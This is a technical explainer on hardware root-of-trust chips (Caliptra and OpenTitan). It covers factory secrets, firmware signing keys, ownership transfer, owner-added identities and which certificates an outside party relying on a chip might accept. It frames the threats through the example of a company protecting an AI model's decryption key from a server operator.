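Like the obfuscation key, K is a netlist constant that the vendor should insert late. Caliptra loads K only in the manufacturing state, so software on a chip in service can't use it to authenticate a new request. A PUF can't supply K, because the HSM must hold the same value. CHIPS Alliance recommends that vendors choose a new K for each project.

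No wafer tester has to handle Caliptra's key, because it is already in the gates when the wafer arrives. This is a clear advantage over OpenTitan's factory system, in which the tester writes the authentication secret into flash and its staff may be able to copy it. But OpenTitan's makers can change their secret from one production run to the next, whereas a Caliptra vendor needs new masks to change its key.

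Because K is a netlist constant, the vendor's engineers, the foundry, the mask shop or a laboratory with one chip could learn it. The public circuit description would help the laboratory by showing where K enters the block. Whoever loads K into the HSM may also see it.

The attack on version 1.0 works again for anyone who has K. Suppose an attacker buys one accelerator and has a laboratory extract K from its gates. An accomplice at the packaging contractor can then send the HSM a request for a laptop's key with a correct tag, and nothing in the request would cause the HSM to reject it.

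Version 2 is still an improvement, because a false request now requires both K and a way to reach the HSM, so controlling the tester is no longer enough. Its weakness is that K remains useful to a thief for as long as the HSM accepts it. CHIPS Alliance expects secrets in the circuit to become worthless after some months or years, but a vendor may keep making the same chip for longer. A buyer should ask whether the HSM limits the number of certificates for each batch and when it will stop accepting K.

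The tag also does not protect against a copied UDS. Someone who has a chip's seed and obfuscation key can compute the chip's private key, even though the chip's own request and certificate are genuine.

### Who endorses the finished chip

Even if the factory does everything well, the relying party needs to know whose authority signed the certificate. Trippel and colleagues, engineers from Google and Microsoft, describe three arrangements.

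| Arrangement | Who writes the seed | Who collects the CSR | Who endorses the chip | How the chip arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor is also the owner | The owner | The owner | The owner, at once or later from a secure database | From a factory process that the owner manages |
| Vendor builds for one owner | The vendor | The vendor, which sends it securely to the owner | The owner, when it takes the chip in | With a UDS but no endorsed certificate |
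| Vendor sells openly | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | With a certificate |

The first arrangement suits a cloud company that designs its own processors, which then doesn't have to trust another firm's certificate authority. The foundry and any contractors could still cheat.

When a vendor builds for one owner, the owner controls the signing key but depends on the vendor's list of requests. The slides don't explain who checks the authentication tags. If the vendor gives K to the owner, one more party can forge requests, and if it doesn't, the owner has to trust the vendor's check. The owner can reduce this risk by comparing each chip's public key with the list once the chips arrive, because a request for a laptop's key would match none of them. This comparison can't show whether the vendor kept a copy of a real chip's seed.

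The main specification describes the endorser as the vendor's provisioning authority, but in the first two arrangements the owner endorses the chips. This matters a lot in the running example, where the owner is probably the server operator. An operator that runs the authority can certify a laptop's key without reading any fuses or bribing anyone in a factory. Its endorsement helps it keep track of its own machines but doesn't protect the company from the operator.

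A chip sold openly is better for the company, because the operator would need help from the vendor or its contractors to get a false key endorsed. If the operator uses chips built to order, the company can ask for a second endorsement from the vendor, which has already collected the CSR. Two authorities can certify the same public key. The second endorsement would help only if the vendor had checked the request itself and wasn't under the operator's control. If the operator designed the chip, there is no independent vendor, and the company would need an outside auditor to watch the operator's authority and count what it signs.

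## Deciding whose code the chip will run

An endorsement helps the company in the running example tell a genuine chip from a laptop, but a genuine chip can still run malicious code. Anyone who can sign early boot code can make the chip sign false reports with its own keys, or pass on the model's decryption key as soon as it arrives. The chip accepts the code because the signature is valid, and the chip's certificates are still genuine, so the attacker doesn't have to extract a secret from the chip or bribe anyone in a factory.

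A stolen identity key lets a thief impersonate one chip, but a stolen signing key lets them sign code for every chip that accepts the key. Microchip's *Code Signing Keys* warns that a compromised signing key can break the chain of trust and let malicious firmware load. The thief still has to get the code onto each chip, which a server operator can do easily.

If the code that measured the firmware isn't itself malicious, the company can still detect malicious firmware because it won't recognise the hash. But a company that accepts any firmware with the maker's signature has no defence against someone who has the maker's key.

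### Who signs each stage on an OpenTitan chip

| Code | Who signs it | What checks the signature |
|---|---|---|
| ROM | Nobody, since it is part of the circuit | Nothing |
| ROM_EXT | The maker, or a customer in the maker's role | ROM, using root keys in fuse memory |
| Owner's bootloader | The owner | ROM_EXT, using keys in the owner's configuration |
| Kernel | The owner | The owner's bootloader |

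According to boot documentation published with Open Se Cura, the signature on the owner's bootloader covers

digest = SHA-256(selected chip settings ‖ code).

The signer chooses which settings to include. If they include the device ID, the signature is valid on only one chip, so an engineer can sign risky test code without making it usable on others.

ROM_EXT is especially sensitive because it runs while the chip can still use the maker's keys. It prepares the keys for later stages, reports on the chip's state and carries out changes of owner. OpenTitan's *SiVal ROM_EXT*, a version for silicon validation (tests of early chips), then closes the flash pages that hold the maker's secrets and moves the key manager to its final stage. After that, owner code can't use the earlier keys.

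A malicious ROM_EXT could leave all this accessible. One of the flash pages is for the wafer authentication secret, which the factory uses to recognise chips before it certifies them. If the factory didn't erase that secret, and other chips share it, a malicious ROM_EXT on one chip could give an accomplice at the factory the secret needed to get a laptop certified as a chip.

### The root keys in fuse memory

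OpenTitan's security overview describes the maker's public keys as stored in ROM, where changing them would require new masks. Earl Grey now keeps them in fuse memory, according to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*. The maker writes them during manufacture and can give each product version (stock-keeping unit, or SKU) its own keys.

There are four slots for elliptic-curve keys and four for SLH-DSA keys. SLH-DSA is a signature scheme built from hash functions, which should withstand quantum computers. An elliptic-curve slot takes 68 bytes, 64 for the public key and 4 for its type. An SLH-DSA slot takes 40 bytes, 32 for the key, 4 for its type and 4 to select a variant of the scheme. A 32-byte hash covers all the slots, so the total is

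4 × 68 + 4 × 40 + 32 = 464 bytes.

The ROM checks this hash before using any of the keys. Public keys aren't secret, but an attacker who burned a few extra bits might turn one into a weaker key.

The type determines when the ROM will accept a key:

| Key type | Lifecycle states in which it works |
|---|---|
| Test | Test unlocked and RMA |
| Production | Production, production end and development |
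| Development | Development only, with debugging of the ROM and ROM_EXT |

The first slot holds a test key, and the other three hold production or development keys. Someone who steals the test key can't use it on a chip in service, as long as the maker recorded the key's type correctly.

A separate part of fuse memory marks each slot as blank, provisioned or revoked, and a slot can only move forward through these states. This part stays writable after manufacture so that the maker can revoke a stolen key. OpenTitan requires ROM_EXT to block access to this part before owner code starts, since malicious owner code could otherwise revoke every key and leave the chip unable to boot. With three slots for production keys, the maker can replace a key at most twice for each scheme. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* notes the same limit for any device that relies on a list of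 keys written in advance.

The "SKU owner", which may be the maker or the customer, manages the production keys. A customer with its own SKU can therefore sign ROM_EXT and act as the maker. Two Earl Grey chips with identical circuits may accept code from different signers. OpenTitan doesn't name the SKU owner for the chips in Chromebooks, so a buyer has to ask whether Nuvoton or Google controls the keys.

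A buyer should also ask whether the ROM requires both an elliptic-curve signature and an SLH-DSA signature. Google describes Earl Grey as the first commercially available open-source root of trust to support secure boot with SLH-DSA. But if a product's ROM accepts an elliptic-curve signature alone, SLH-DSA support doesn't protect against someone who can forge that signature.

### Transferring a chip to a new owner

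ROM_EXT has to know whose bootloader to accept, and the answer changes when someone sells the chip. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes a procedure in which the current owner unlocks the chip, the current owner or the maker endorses the new owner's keys, and the chip locks again. A newer draft from OpenTitan works like this when the current owner names a successor:

1. **Unlock and endorse.** The current owner signs a command that contains the chip's identification number, the new owner's public key and a random number from the chip. After a restart, ROM_EXT checks the signature and stores a hash of the new owner's key. The random number changes after every successful command, so nobody can reuse an old one.
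2. **Configure.** The new owner writes a configuration that lists the keys for its own firmware, and signs it with its owner key. ROM_EXT checks it at the next restart.
3. **Try the new firmware.** The new owner puts its firmware in the spare half of flash and restarts the chip. If there is no valid firmware there, the chip boots the old half with the old configuration.
4. **Lock.** The new owner signs an activation command. ROM_EXT makes the new configuration permanent and stops accepting others.

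The current owner can also unlock the chip without naming a successor, but then anyone who gets hold of it in transit can claim it. The older procedure prevents this by requiring an endorsement of the new owner's keys after the chip is unlocked. A buyer should ask which procedure the chip's ROM_EXT follows.

The seller should erase its own secrets first. In the older procedure, the chip erases the previous owner's code and data and generates a new random secret for the new owner, whose identity then needs new certificates. In the newer draft, activation is supposed to erase the previous owner's half of flash, but the command's definition marks its erase option as "currently unimplemented".

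An owner has separate keys for configuration, unlocking, activation and firmware. OpenTitan suggests keeping the configuration key in an offline HSM that requires several people's approval to use, while the activation key could be online. By default, someone who stole the unlock key could use it to transfer the chip to a new owner. To prevent this, the owner can restrict the key to changes that keep the same owner, or disable unlocking and have the chip accept only newer configurations that the owner has signed. An owner that disables unlocking has to change that setting before it can transfer ownership to a buyer.

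A maker can instead sell a fixed-owner version with ownership transfer disabled. ROM_EXT then contains the keys for the owner's bootloader, so changing the owner's keys requires a new ROM_EXT signed by the maker. This could suit the company in the running example if the fixed owner is a firm it trusts, but the company gains nothing if the fixed owner is the server operator.

### How far ownership transfer replaces co-signing

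With co-signing, a maker and its customer must both sign an update. Google says ownership transfer helps users move away from this and puts them "in full control" of their own update schedule. That is correct for the bootloader, kernel and applications. ROM_EXT checks only the owner's signature, so the owner can release a fix without waiting for the maker.

If somebody finds a flaw in ROM_EXT, the chip's owner has to wait for the maker to sign a new version, unless the owner is also the SKU owner. The ROM doesn't require the owner's signature on ROM_EXT, so the maker can approve new versions alone.

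The maker's control of ROM_EXT also weakens the owner's other protections. According to the older specification, the maker can't unlock a chip that someone else owns. But ROM_EXT enforces that rule, and the maker could sign a version that doesn't. Someone would still have to install that version on the chip, so the maker can't take over distant chips just by signing it.

The end of co-signing may be a disadvantage for the company. If the server operator owns an OpenTitan chip, the operator alone chooses everything that runs after ROM_EXT. With co-signing, the operator would need the maker's approval to run code that steals the model. The company can make up for this by accepting only owner code whose hash it knows, but then it must examine each new version itself.

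### Caliptra's two signatures

Caliptra requires co-signing only for its own firmware. CHIPS Alliance wants the vendor to confirm that the firmware is genuine and the owner to authorise each update, and it gives their signatures equal weight.

CHIPS Alliance publishes the source code but doesn't sign the firmware for finished chips. Each vendor burns a hash of its own keys into its chips and signs its own version of the firmware. When the project fixes a bug, a server with Caliptra blocks from three vendors needs three new firmware images, each signed by a different vendor. A vendor could also sign modified code.

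The CHIPS Alliance ROM specification for version 2.1 requires four valid signatures on a firmware image. The vendor and the owner each sign once with an elliptic-curve key and once with a post-quantum key, using either ML-DSA or the hash-based scheme LMS. The signatures cover only a short header, but the header contains a hash of a table, and the table contains hashes of the firmware's two parts. Changing any byte of the code therefore makes the image invalid.

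The fuses hold a single 384-bit hash of two lists of the vendor's public keys, which come with the firmware. One list has up to four elliptic-curve keys, and the other has up to four ML-DSA keys or 32 LMS keys, all recorded as hashes. The ROM first checks the lists against the hash in the fuses, then checks that the keys in use are on the lists and not revoked. Storing only the hash saves fuse memory, but the vendor can't add a key later because that would change the hash.

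Requiring two schemes protects against a mathematical break in one of them. It offers less protection against theft if the vendor keeps both private keys in the same place.

### When the fuses hold no owner key

According to CHIPS Alliance, the fuse for the owner's key hash can be left at zero. The ROM then skips the hash comparison and accepts whatever owner public keys the firmware image contains. It still checks the owner's signatures, but anyone can create a key pair, put the public key in the image and sign as the owner, so only the vendor's signature limits what the chip will run.

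A thief who has stolen the vendor's signing keys still needs the owner's private keys to run code on a chip that has an owner hash in its fuses. If the chip has no owner hash, the thief can generate new owner keys on a laptop. Caliptra includes the owner's key in its attestation, so a relying party can notice an unfamiliar owner, but only if it knows which key to expect.

In the running example, the operator can probably sign as the owner in either case, so the company depends mainly on the vendor to refuse to sign malicious firmware. This is still better than depending on the operator alone, as long as the operator and the vendor are different firms.

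An owner can also avoid burning its key permanently. In CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, a scheme for subsystem mode, the chip keeps the owner's keys in a file in ordinary flash and protects it with an HMAC tag. The key for the tag is

K = KDF(secret unique to the chip, c),

where c is a counter in the fuses. An odd value of c means that the chip is locked to an owner, and an even value means that it isn't. Every lock or unlock adds one. An attacker can't edit the file without K, use a file from another chip, or restore an old file after the counter has moved on.

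Until someone locks the chip, anyone who can send it commands can install their own ownership key. An owner who doesn't want to sign code can lock the chip in a "disabled" state to keep others from claiming it. Each lock or unlock uses one bit of a 128-bit counter, so the chip allows 128 changes, or 64 cycles of locking and unlocking. CHIPS Alliance incorrectly gives the limit as 256 changes.

The vendor may also keep a recovery key for chips whose ownership file is damaged. With this key it can remove the old owner and return the chip to an unclaimed state. A thief who had the key and could erase the flash could cause that damage deliberately and take over a locked chip. The vendor can prevent this by leaving the recovery key's fuses blank, but then an owner who loses the file and its backups can't use this procedure to rescue the chip.

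### Revoking keys and blocking old firmware

If a vendor's first elliptic-curve key leaks, the vendor can sign new firmware with its second key and have the chip burn a fuse that revokes the first. Until that fuse burns, the chip accepts both keys. A server operator who wants to use the stolen key has no reason to help burn the fuse, and the vendor may have no way to force the operator to do it. The attestation records which vendor key signed the firmware, so the company can reject firmware signed with the leaked key even if the chip still accepts it.

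Old firmware presents a similar problem, because its signatures remain valid after somebody finds a flaw in it. Each Caliptra image has a security version number, and the ROM rejects an image whose number is below the minimum in the fuses. Suppose version 5 has a flaw and version 6 fixes it. Even after installing version 6, the operator can reinstall version 5 until someone raises the minimum to 6.

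CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra chips to support a minimum firmware version of up to at least 64, and expects vendors to raise the minimum sparingly. A vendor can also disable the version check with one fuse, for example if another chip on the board controls updates. The company should therefore set its own minimum and compare it with the version in the attestation. On OpenTitan, the owner can reset the minimum version for its own bootloader, so an operator could deliberately return to an older, flawed version.

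Caliptra gives secrets some protection from old firmware even when it is allowed to run. The ROM derives a separate key for each security version:

key for version n − 1 = KDF(key for version n)

Firmware at version 6 can compute the keys for version 5 and below, but version 5 can't reverse the calculation to get the key for version 6. If a server encrypts stored data with the version 6 key, going back to version 5 makes that data unreadable. When the firmware changes without a full restart, the ROM bases the keys on the lowest version that has run since the last cold start. Otherwise, flawed code that ran earlier might get access to the newer version's keys.

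### Where makers keep their signing keys

The public documents cover development keys in much more detail than production keys. OpenTitan's *Signing Guide* describes how developers keep keys for test and development chips on NitroKeys, which are small USB security devices. The signing tool reads the NitroKey's PIN from a file on the developer's computer, so someone who breaks into that computer might be able to sign code while the NitroKey is plugged in. That risk is reasonable for test keys but wouldn't be for production keys.

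For silicon validation, OpenTitan keeps an owner key in Google's cloud key service, and developers use it by signing in with an opentitan.org account. An OpenTitan guide also demonstrates an offline procedure for keys that should not be reachable over a network. An engineer builds the firmware and computes its hash, staff take the hash to a secure facility, and the people there sign it at a ceremony. The engineer then attaches the signatures to the firmware. The demonstration uses public test keys, and the guide doesn't identify who holds the production ROM_EXT keys or how many people must approve a signature.

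CHIPS Alliance recommends that vendors create their LMS keys in several HSMs in different places. An LMS key can make only a limited number of signatures (32,768 with Caliptra's settings), each from a different position in the key. Using a position twice can let an attacker forge a signature. HSMs with separate keys don't have to coordinate which positions they have used, and a fire or theft at one site doesn't affect the others.

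For comparison, Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes an in-person ceremony for Google's own Titan chips, in which Google registers each factory provisioning station's signing key when the station enters service. The station keeps its private key only in memory that empties when the power goes off. These keys sign records of new chips rather than firmware, so the ceremony doesn't show who can sign ROM_EXT. A buyer of OpenTitan or Caliptra has to ask the maker for its own procedure.

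### The MSI leak and PKfail

In spring 2023, the ransomware group Money Message broke into the computer maker MSI and published stolen files. The security firm Binarly reported in May that the files included private firmware-signing keys for 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard checks a PC's earliest firmware against the manufacturer's key, whose hash is burned into the hardware. MSI couldn't change that hash in computers it had already sold, so the leaked keys stayed useful to anyone who could write to their firmware chips.

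Such a leak would do less harm to OpenTitan and Caliptra because they have spare keys and can revoke the stolen one. But this works only if the maker stores the spares separately, since a thief who took every production key from one server would leave the maker with no key to switch to.

A different mistake led to PKfail, which Binarly disclosed in July 2024. Many PC makers had shipped computers with a test key from the firmware supplier American Megatrends, even though its certificate was labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The computers used this key as their Platform Key, which controls the list of signers that Secure Boot accepts. Someone had posted the private half on GitHub in a file protected by a four-character password. The leaked key worked on more than 200 models. Binarly found 21 other test keys in use, and more than 10% of the firmware images in its collection contained a test key.

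An OpenTitan maker could repeat this mistake by burning one of the repository's public test keys into a production slot. OpenTitan's key types wouldn't prevent this if the maker also marked the key as a production key. Anyone could then sign a ROM_EXT that the chip would accept. A buyer can check for this without a laboratory, because a signed OpenTitan image contains the public key that verifies it. The buyer can compare that key with the test keys in the repository. Caliptra images also contain their public keys.

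### Rebuilding signed firmware from source

A signature shows who approved an image but not what source code it was built from. An outsider can check this by compiling the source and comparing the result with the maker's image. The outsider can't create the maker's signature but can copy it from the released image. If the rest of the bytes match, adding the copied signature reproduces the complete signed file.

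OpenTitan's reproducible builds should make this possible for ROM_EXT, as they do for the ROM, but the outsider also needs the public key that goes into the image. If the maker keeps its changes private, the outsider may be able to rebuild OpenTitan's public ROM_EXT but not the one on a particular chip.

Caliptra's image format makes the comparison easier. The table in each image gives a separate hash for each part of the firmware, along with the identifier of the source version the builder used. An outsider can compile that version and compare the hashes without handling the signatures. The identifier alone doesn't prove which source was used, since the builder could enter any value. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* promises "repeatable build environments" for the control processor beside Caliptra, but these don't guarantee identical bytes. The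 chip's vendor also writes some of that processor's software and may not publish it.

A mismatch can come from a different compiler version, so it doesn't prove tampering. A match shows that the maker signed what the public source produces, so a reviewer's findings about the source also apply to the chip's firmware, though the source may still have flaws.

The people at a signing ceremony can use the same check. They receive only a hash, which looks equally random for good and malicious firmware. If two of them compile the source on separate computers and get the same hash, an attacker would have to compromise both computers, the compiler or the source to get them to sign malicious code.

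## Adding the buyer's own identity and certificates

A buyer can't see what happened to a chip's secrets in the factory, but it can have the chip make a new key after delivery and certify that key with the buyer's own certificate authority. Someone who copied the factory secrets can't compute the new key, and a later theft of the maker's signing key doesn't affect chips the buyer has already registered. The buyer still has to rely on the maker's certificate once, to recognise the chip when it arrives. A new key doesn't protect against altered gates or malicious firmware that the maker signed.

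In the running example, the buyer is probably the server operator, so these measures mainly protect the operator. The company that holds the model's key has to decide how far an outsider can rely on the operator's certificate.

### Caliptra's second identity key

Field entropy is a set of random bits that the owner burns into a Caliptra chip's fuses after delivery. The chip mixes them with its factory secret to make LDevID (local device identity), its second identity key. In outline,

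local secret = KDF(identity secret, field entropy)

LDevID key = KeyGen(local secret)

where the identity secret is the one that also produces IDevID, the chip's permanent key. The new LDevID takes effect at the next reset. IDevID signs the certificate for LDevID, which signs the certificate for the first firmware's key. CHIPS Alliance included this feature because nobody can renew IDevID, and it wants owners to depend on that key as little as possible.

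Owners don't have to burn a secret into the fuses. If they leave those fuses blank, the chip still derives an LDevID, but anyone who has the chip's UDS can derive it too. An LDevID certificate therefore doesn't show whether the owner added a secret, so an outsider has to ask.

### A chip whose secret leaked at the factory

Suppose an attacker at the factory copied one chip's UDS. The attacker can compute the private key for IDevID on a laptop, and also the one for the first LDevID, since the field entropy fuses are still blank. The operator then receives the chip and burns 128 random bits. After a reset the chip has a new LDevID, and the attacker would have to try up to 2^128 values to find its private key. The attacker can still imitate IDevID for the life of the chip.

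The new LDevID key helps only if the operator registers the key the chip actually holds. An attacker who has copied the chip's IDevID key can create a key pair on a laptop and use the copied key to sign a certificate that presents the pair as the chip's LDevID, and this certificate is as valid as the real one. If the operator enrols chips over a network and accepts any LDevID with a good IDevID signature, an attacker who can also intercept the connection can get the laptop's key registered in place of the chip's.

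CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners to assume at registration that an attacker already has the UDS, and not to rely on IDevID's signature alone. The intake process has to resist a remote attacker positioned between the chip and the registration service.

Physical control can provide the missing evidence. Staff could put the server in a locked room with no outside network, connect to it by cable, have it burn the entropy, restart it and read the new public key. They could then send a fresh random number and check the returned signature against that key. A laptop elsewhere couldn't answer, so the key must belong to something in the room.

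It might still belong to a counterfeit chip that contains the copied UDS. Staff can look for a counterfeit by comparing packages and serial numbers with the maker's shipping records, but only a laboratory could examine the circuit.

After registration, the operator should check the chip's later certificates against the recorded LDevID. CHIPS Alliance advises owners not to accept another LDevID based on the IDevID's endorsement unless the chip goes through intake again. Otherwise the attacker could later present the laptop's key as a replacement.

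The random bits could come from the chip's own generator or from the operator's equipment. Each source carries the same risk as it does for the factory seed, so a buyer should ask the vendor which one the chip uses.

### Two slots or four

CHIPS Alliance's documents give different layouts for the fuses. The main specification describes two slots of 16 bytes, the provisioning guide lists four partitions of 8 bytes for subsystem release 2.1.1, and the ROM documentation gives a single register of 256 bits. All three layouts add up to 32 bytes.

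The division affects how strong each refresh is. Eight bytes have 2^64 possible values, and an attacker who has the UDS could test guesses against the chip's public key. That would be very expensive, but perhaps not impossible for a government. Under Caliptra's threat model, cryptography with less than 128 bits of security gives no protection. A buyer whose chip has four partitions should therefore burn two at a time, which allows two strong refreshes, the same number as two larger slots would.

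Trippel and colleagues note that each fuse word can be programmed only once, so burning all 32 bytes at intake would leave none to program later. It makes sense to burn sixteen and keep the other sixteen in reserve, because sixteen bytes are already too many to guess.

A second-hand buyer may find no blank field entropy slots left. CHIPS Alliance designed field entropy mainly for people who buy new parts. The used chip still works and its keys are still unique, but the new owner can't shut out anyone who copied its fuses earlier, including the previous owner.

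Repairs create a similar problem. A technician who reads the fuses after the owner has burned them gets the UDS and the field entropy, and can compute the registered LDevID from them. If a server comes back from repair, the operator can burn the spare slot and register the chip again. If the chip never comes back, the operator should remove its LDevID from the list of accepted keys, because a thief could keep using that identity even after the chip is scrapped.

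Caliptra has no general online service for revoking LDevID certificates, so the operator needs a list of the ones it accepts. CHIPS Alliance tells owners either to keep such a list or to revoke an authority higher in the chain, but revoking an authority could also disable many good chips.

### Owner personalization on OpenTitan

OpenTitan's equivalent is called owner personalization. The buyer can do it after delivery or pay the maker to do it in the factory. The second option is less work, but the factory's equipment then handles the exchange between the chip and the buyer's service, and the buyer has no intake process of its own to rely on. OpenTitan encourages owners to plan for provisioning after manufacture, in this order:

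1. The buyer imports the chips' device IDs and the maker's certificates into its own registry.
2. The buyer takes ownership of the chip, which installs its code-signing keys, and loads its own software.
3. The host, meaning the computer that contains the chip, asks for the chip's certificates. The chip also creates a temporary key pair and signs the public half with its Owner Identity key.
4. The buyer's provisioning service checks that signature against the certificates and the registry. It then issues an owner certificate signed by the buyer's authority, and encrypts any further secrets so that only the chip can read them.
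5. The chip decrypts the secrets and installs them along with the certificate. The host asks for the certificates again, and this time the chain starts from the buyer's authority.

The chip's software already contains the provisioning service's public key, so an impostor can't install its own secrets in step 5.

The Owner Identity key is new because the chip gets a new random secret when it changes hands. OpenTitan gives the derivation, in outline, as

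owner key = KDF(creator root key, owner secret, software value),

where the software value is tied to the owner's bootloader. A thief who copied the creator root key at the factory lacks the owner secret, just as the thief in the Caliptra example lacks the field entropy. OpenTitan keeps the owner secret in flash instead of fuses, so the chip can replace it at every transfer and isn't limited to two refreshes. The owner has to issue a new certificate each time, and also whenever a bootloader update changes the software value.

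### What the new chain inherits from the maker

The buyer's authority is at the top of the chain, but step 4 still depends on the maker's certificate. A thief who can compute the Creator Identity key on a laptop can sign a certificate for a false Owner Identity, and a provisioning service with no other evidence will accept it. OpenTitan allows that service to be remote, so buyers need the same control over intake as they do with Caliptra.

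The new key also depends on ROM_EXT, which is code that the maker signs. According to OpenTitan, ROM_EXT generates the owner secret during the transfer. A malicious ROM_EXT could make the secret predictable or leak it, and the owner certificate would look the same.

If the maker discovers a false chip and revokes its certificate, a certificate chain that starts from the buyer's authority will still pass every signature check. OpenTitan therefore expects the owner to record which Creator certificate each Owner certificate came from, so that the owner can revoke the matching Owner certificate too. A buyer can't do this if it discards the maker's certificates after intake.

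OpenTitan warns that updating ROM_EXT in the field may invalidate the Creator Identity and its certificate. Unless the owners share a registry, the next buyer of a used chip then has to accept a Creator certificate supplied by the seller. A dishonest seller could exploit this, so the buyer should ask whether the maker or an independent registry has a record of the current key.

Palmer, Edery and colleagues (2023), in *Attestation of System Components v1.1*, set out requirements for data-center devices in general and let an owner either add its own certificate chain or replace the maker's. Replacing the maker's chain saves storage, but then nobody can securely restore the device to its factory state in the field, and it has to go back to whoever provisioned it. They also advise owners to take ownership as early as possible, because until then an attacker could install their own key and use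 it later to authorise malicious updates.

### A standard way to enrol a chip

Until recently, an operator with chips from several vendors needed a different enrolment procedure for each. Caliptra's specification leaves owner certificates out of scope, and the chip doesn't produce a certificate signing request for LDevID, so owners have had to use proprietary methods.

The Open Compute Project is drafting a common procedure, the Device Identity Provisioning specification. It uses SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), which server components use to exchange certificates and measurements. SPDM already has a command for requesting a CSR, but only the key being certified signs the CSR that comes back, the same weakness Caliptra 1.0 had in the factory.

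The draft addresses this problem with the attested CSR, which earlier versions call an envelope-signed CSR. The buyer sends the chip a 32-byte random number. The chip signs a message containing the CSR, that number and a list of the inputs to the key, using an attestation key that the buyer can already trace to the maker's certificate. An attacker who has none of the chip's secrets can't substitute another key or replay an old message. The CSR's own signature can be all zeros, so the method also works for keys such as LDevID that can't sign a request.

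The attested CSR doesn't stop an attacker who has copied the UDS, who can use IDevID to certify a false LDevID, continue the chain down to a false attestation key, and sign the whole message on a laptop. The list of inputs doesn't rule this out either. It records that LDevID depends on the owner's fuses, but a chip with blank fuses might give the same list.

CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* applies the draft to Caliptra. The maker's certificate is in slot 0, which is read-only. The buyer first checks the chip through that slot, then requests an attested CSR for LDevID, issues a certificate and installs it in slot 2. Finally, the buyer reads the certificate back and asks for an attestation through the new slot.

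Slot 3 is for a tenant, someone who rents the server. In the running example, the company could use it to certify the chip's key with its own certificate authority. But it would do so remotely, with no control over the room where the server sits, so its only evidence at enrolment would be the maker's certificate chain. From then on, it would accept only the key it had certified, which is useful if somebody later steals the maker's signing key.

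A buyer or tenant must also choose which key to certify. LDevID stays the same when the firmware changes. The key below it, the FMC alias key, depends on the first firmware and the security state, so a certificate for that key stops matching if either changes. This gives the buyer or tenant an automatic check, but requires a new certificate after each such change. The old certificate works again if the operator restores the old firmware, so this check isn't a form of revocation.

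Chips also have to control who may write to the slots. CHIPS Alliance warns that an attacker could otherwise install false certificates, overwrite someone else's, or wear out the flash with repeated writes. It assigns separate credentials to the vendor, the owner and the tenant. Before a chip reaches the production state, one well-known test credential works for all three, which is another reason to check the lifecycle state at intake.

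### Where the new proposals stand

CHIPS Alliance (2026) previewed talks on both this specification and certificate refresh for the Open Compute Project's summit on October 12–15 (Liang, 2026, *OCP 2026 shifts AI competition from chips to rack-scale systems*). Neither proposal seems to have been publicly announced as a finished standard since then.

The attested CSR is further along. Early adopters can already use it through SPDM's vendor-defined messages, which let an organisation add its own commands. According to the preview, the Open Compute Project expects SPDM 1.5 to include it and Caliptra to adopt it. However, in one published version of the draft, the sections on discovering a chip's keys and on confidential computing are blank, and the section on installing certificates names the SPDM command but gives no details. The preview does mention a method for discovering keys. A buyer should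 ask which version of the draft a chip implements, since two vendors could both say they support the draft but sell chips that don't work with the same enrolment software.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, is working on the same problem. Its *Remote Attestation with CSRs* (2025), also a draft, puts the attestation inside the CSR, whereas the Open Compute Project puts the CSR inside a signed attestation. The IETF's approach may suit existing certificate authorities better because they already accept CSRs.

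Emre Karabulut and Vishal Mhatre of Microsoft have proposed a way to refresh Caliptra's certificates without using up many fuses. The chip would derive a new identity from its internal secrets and bind it with a "wrapper key". This could remove the limit of two refreshes. Each new identity would be cryptographically separate from the last, so second-hand buyers could have one separate from the previous owner's.

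So far the refresh is a proposal with a short public abstract. The abstract doesn't specify which Caliptra release will include it or how the chip would prevent someone from restoring an older identity. It is also unclear whether a thief with the UDS could compute the refreshed keys. If every input came from secrets that already existed at the factory, a refresh would change the keys, but the thief could still compute them.

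### Which certificate an outsider should accept

The company in the running example has three reasonable policies. It can accept the maker's certificate, accept the operator's, or require both for the same chip.

| Attack or cost | Maker's certificate only | Operator's certificate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider copied the chip's factory secrets | Succeeds | Fails if intake was sound | Fails if intake was sound |
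| An outsider stole the maker's signing key | Succeeds until the company stops accepting the affected certificates | Fails for chips registered earlier | Fails unless the operator also certifies the false chip |
| The operator certifies its own laptop | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| The operator has a chip's factory secrets | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Work for the company | Follow every vendor's authority and revocations | Follow one authority | Follow all of them |

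Relying only on the operator's certificate is convenient, but it doesn't protect the company from the operator. Even an honest operator could have a careless intake process, and its certificate would look the same as a careful operator's.

The maker's certificate alone protects better against the operator. But it doesn't show who has the chip, so an outsider with one set of stolen factory secrets could pose as a server in the operator's data center. Palmer and colleagues require verifiers to check certificates back to the maker's root, but make the owner's certificate optional. The newer draft lets a verifier rely on the operator's root alone, which suits a cloud company better than its customers.

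Requiring both the maker's and the operator's certificates is safest, provided the company checks that they belong to the same chip. On a Caliptra chip, the maker normally certifies IDevID and the operator might certify LDevID. The company should follow the maker's chain down to LDevID, check that the operator's certificate contains the same public key, and accept only an attestation that comes from that key. If it checked the chains separately, the operator could present the maker's chain from a real chip with its own certificate for a laptop. Accepting either certificate alone would be even less safe, since an attacker could pick the weaker authority.

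On OpenTitan, both chains can lead to the same Owner Identity key, so the comparison is simple. But the owner certificate identifies the device, so OpenTitan intends it for use only within the owner's infrastructure. An operator that serves outside customers is supposed to derive separate identities for them. The company would then need proof that its identity comes from a key that both authorities certified.

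Requiring a second certificate reduces reliability. If a vendor's authority is compromised and the vendor revokes it, a company that requires both certificates must reject every chip certified under that authority, even if the operator registered the chips properly years before. The company can reduce this problem by recording each chip's LDevID key when it first accepts the chip, and continuing to accept those keys if it can show that the record predates the compromise.

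None of these policies deals with an operator that has extracted a chip's secrets or bribed someone in the factory to copy them. An independent auditor at intake could help in the bribery case. The auditor would watch the chips burn new entropy into their fuses, read each LDevID directly and give the company a signed list of them. The operator could then imitate a chip's IDevID on a laptop, but not its LDevID, unless it later opened the chip and read the new fuses.

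## Chips in use and their outside evaluation

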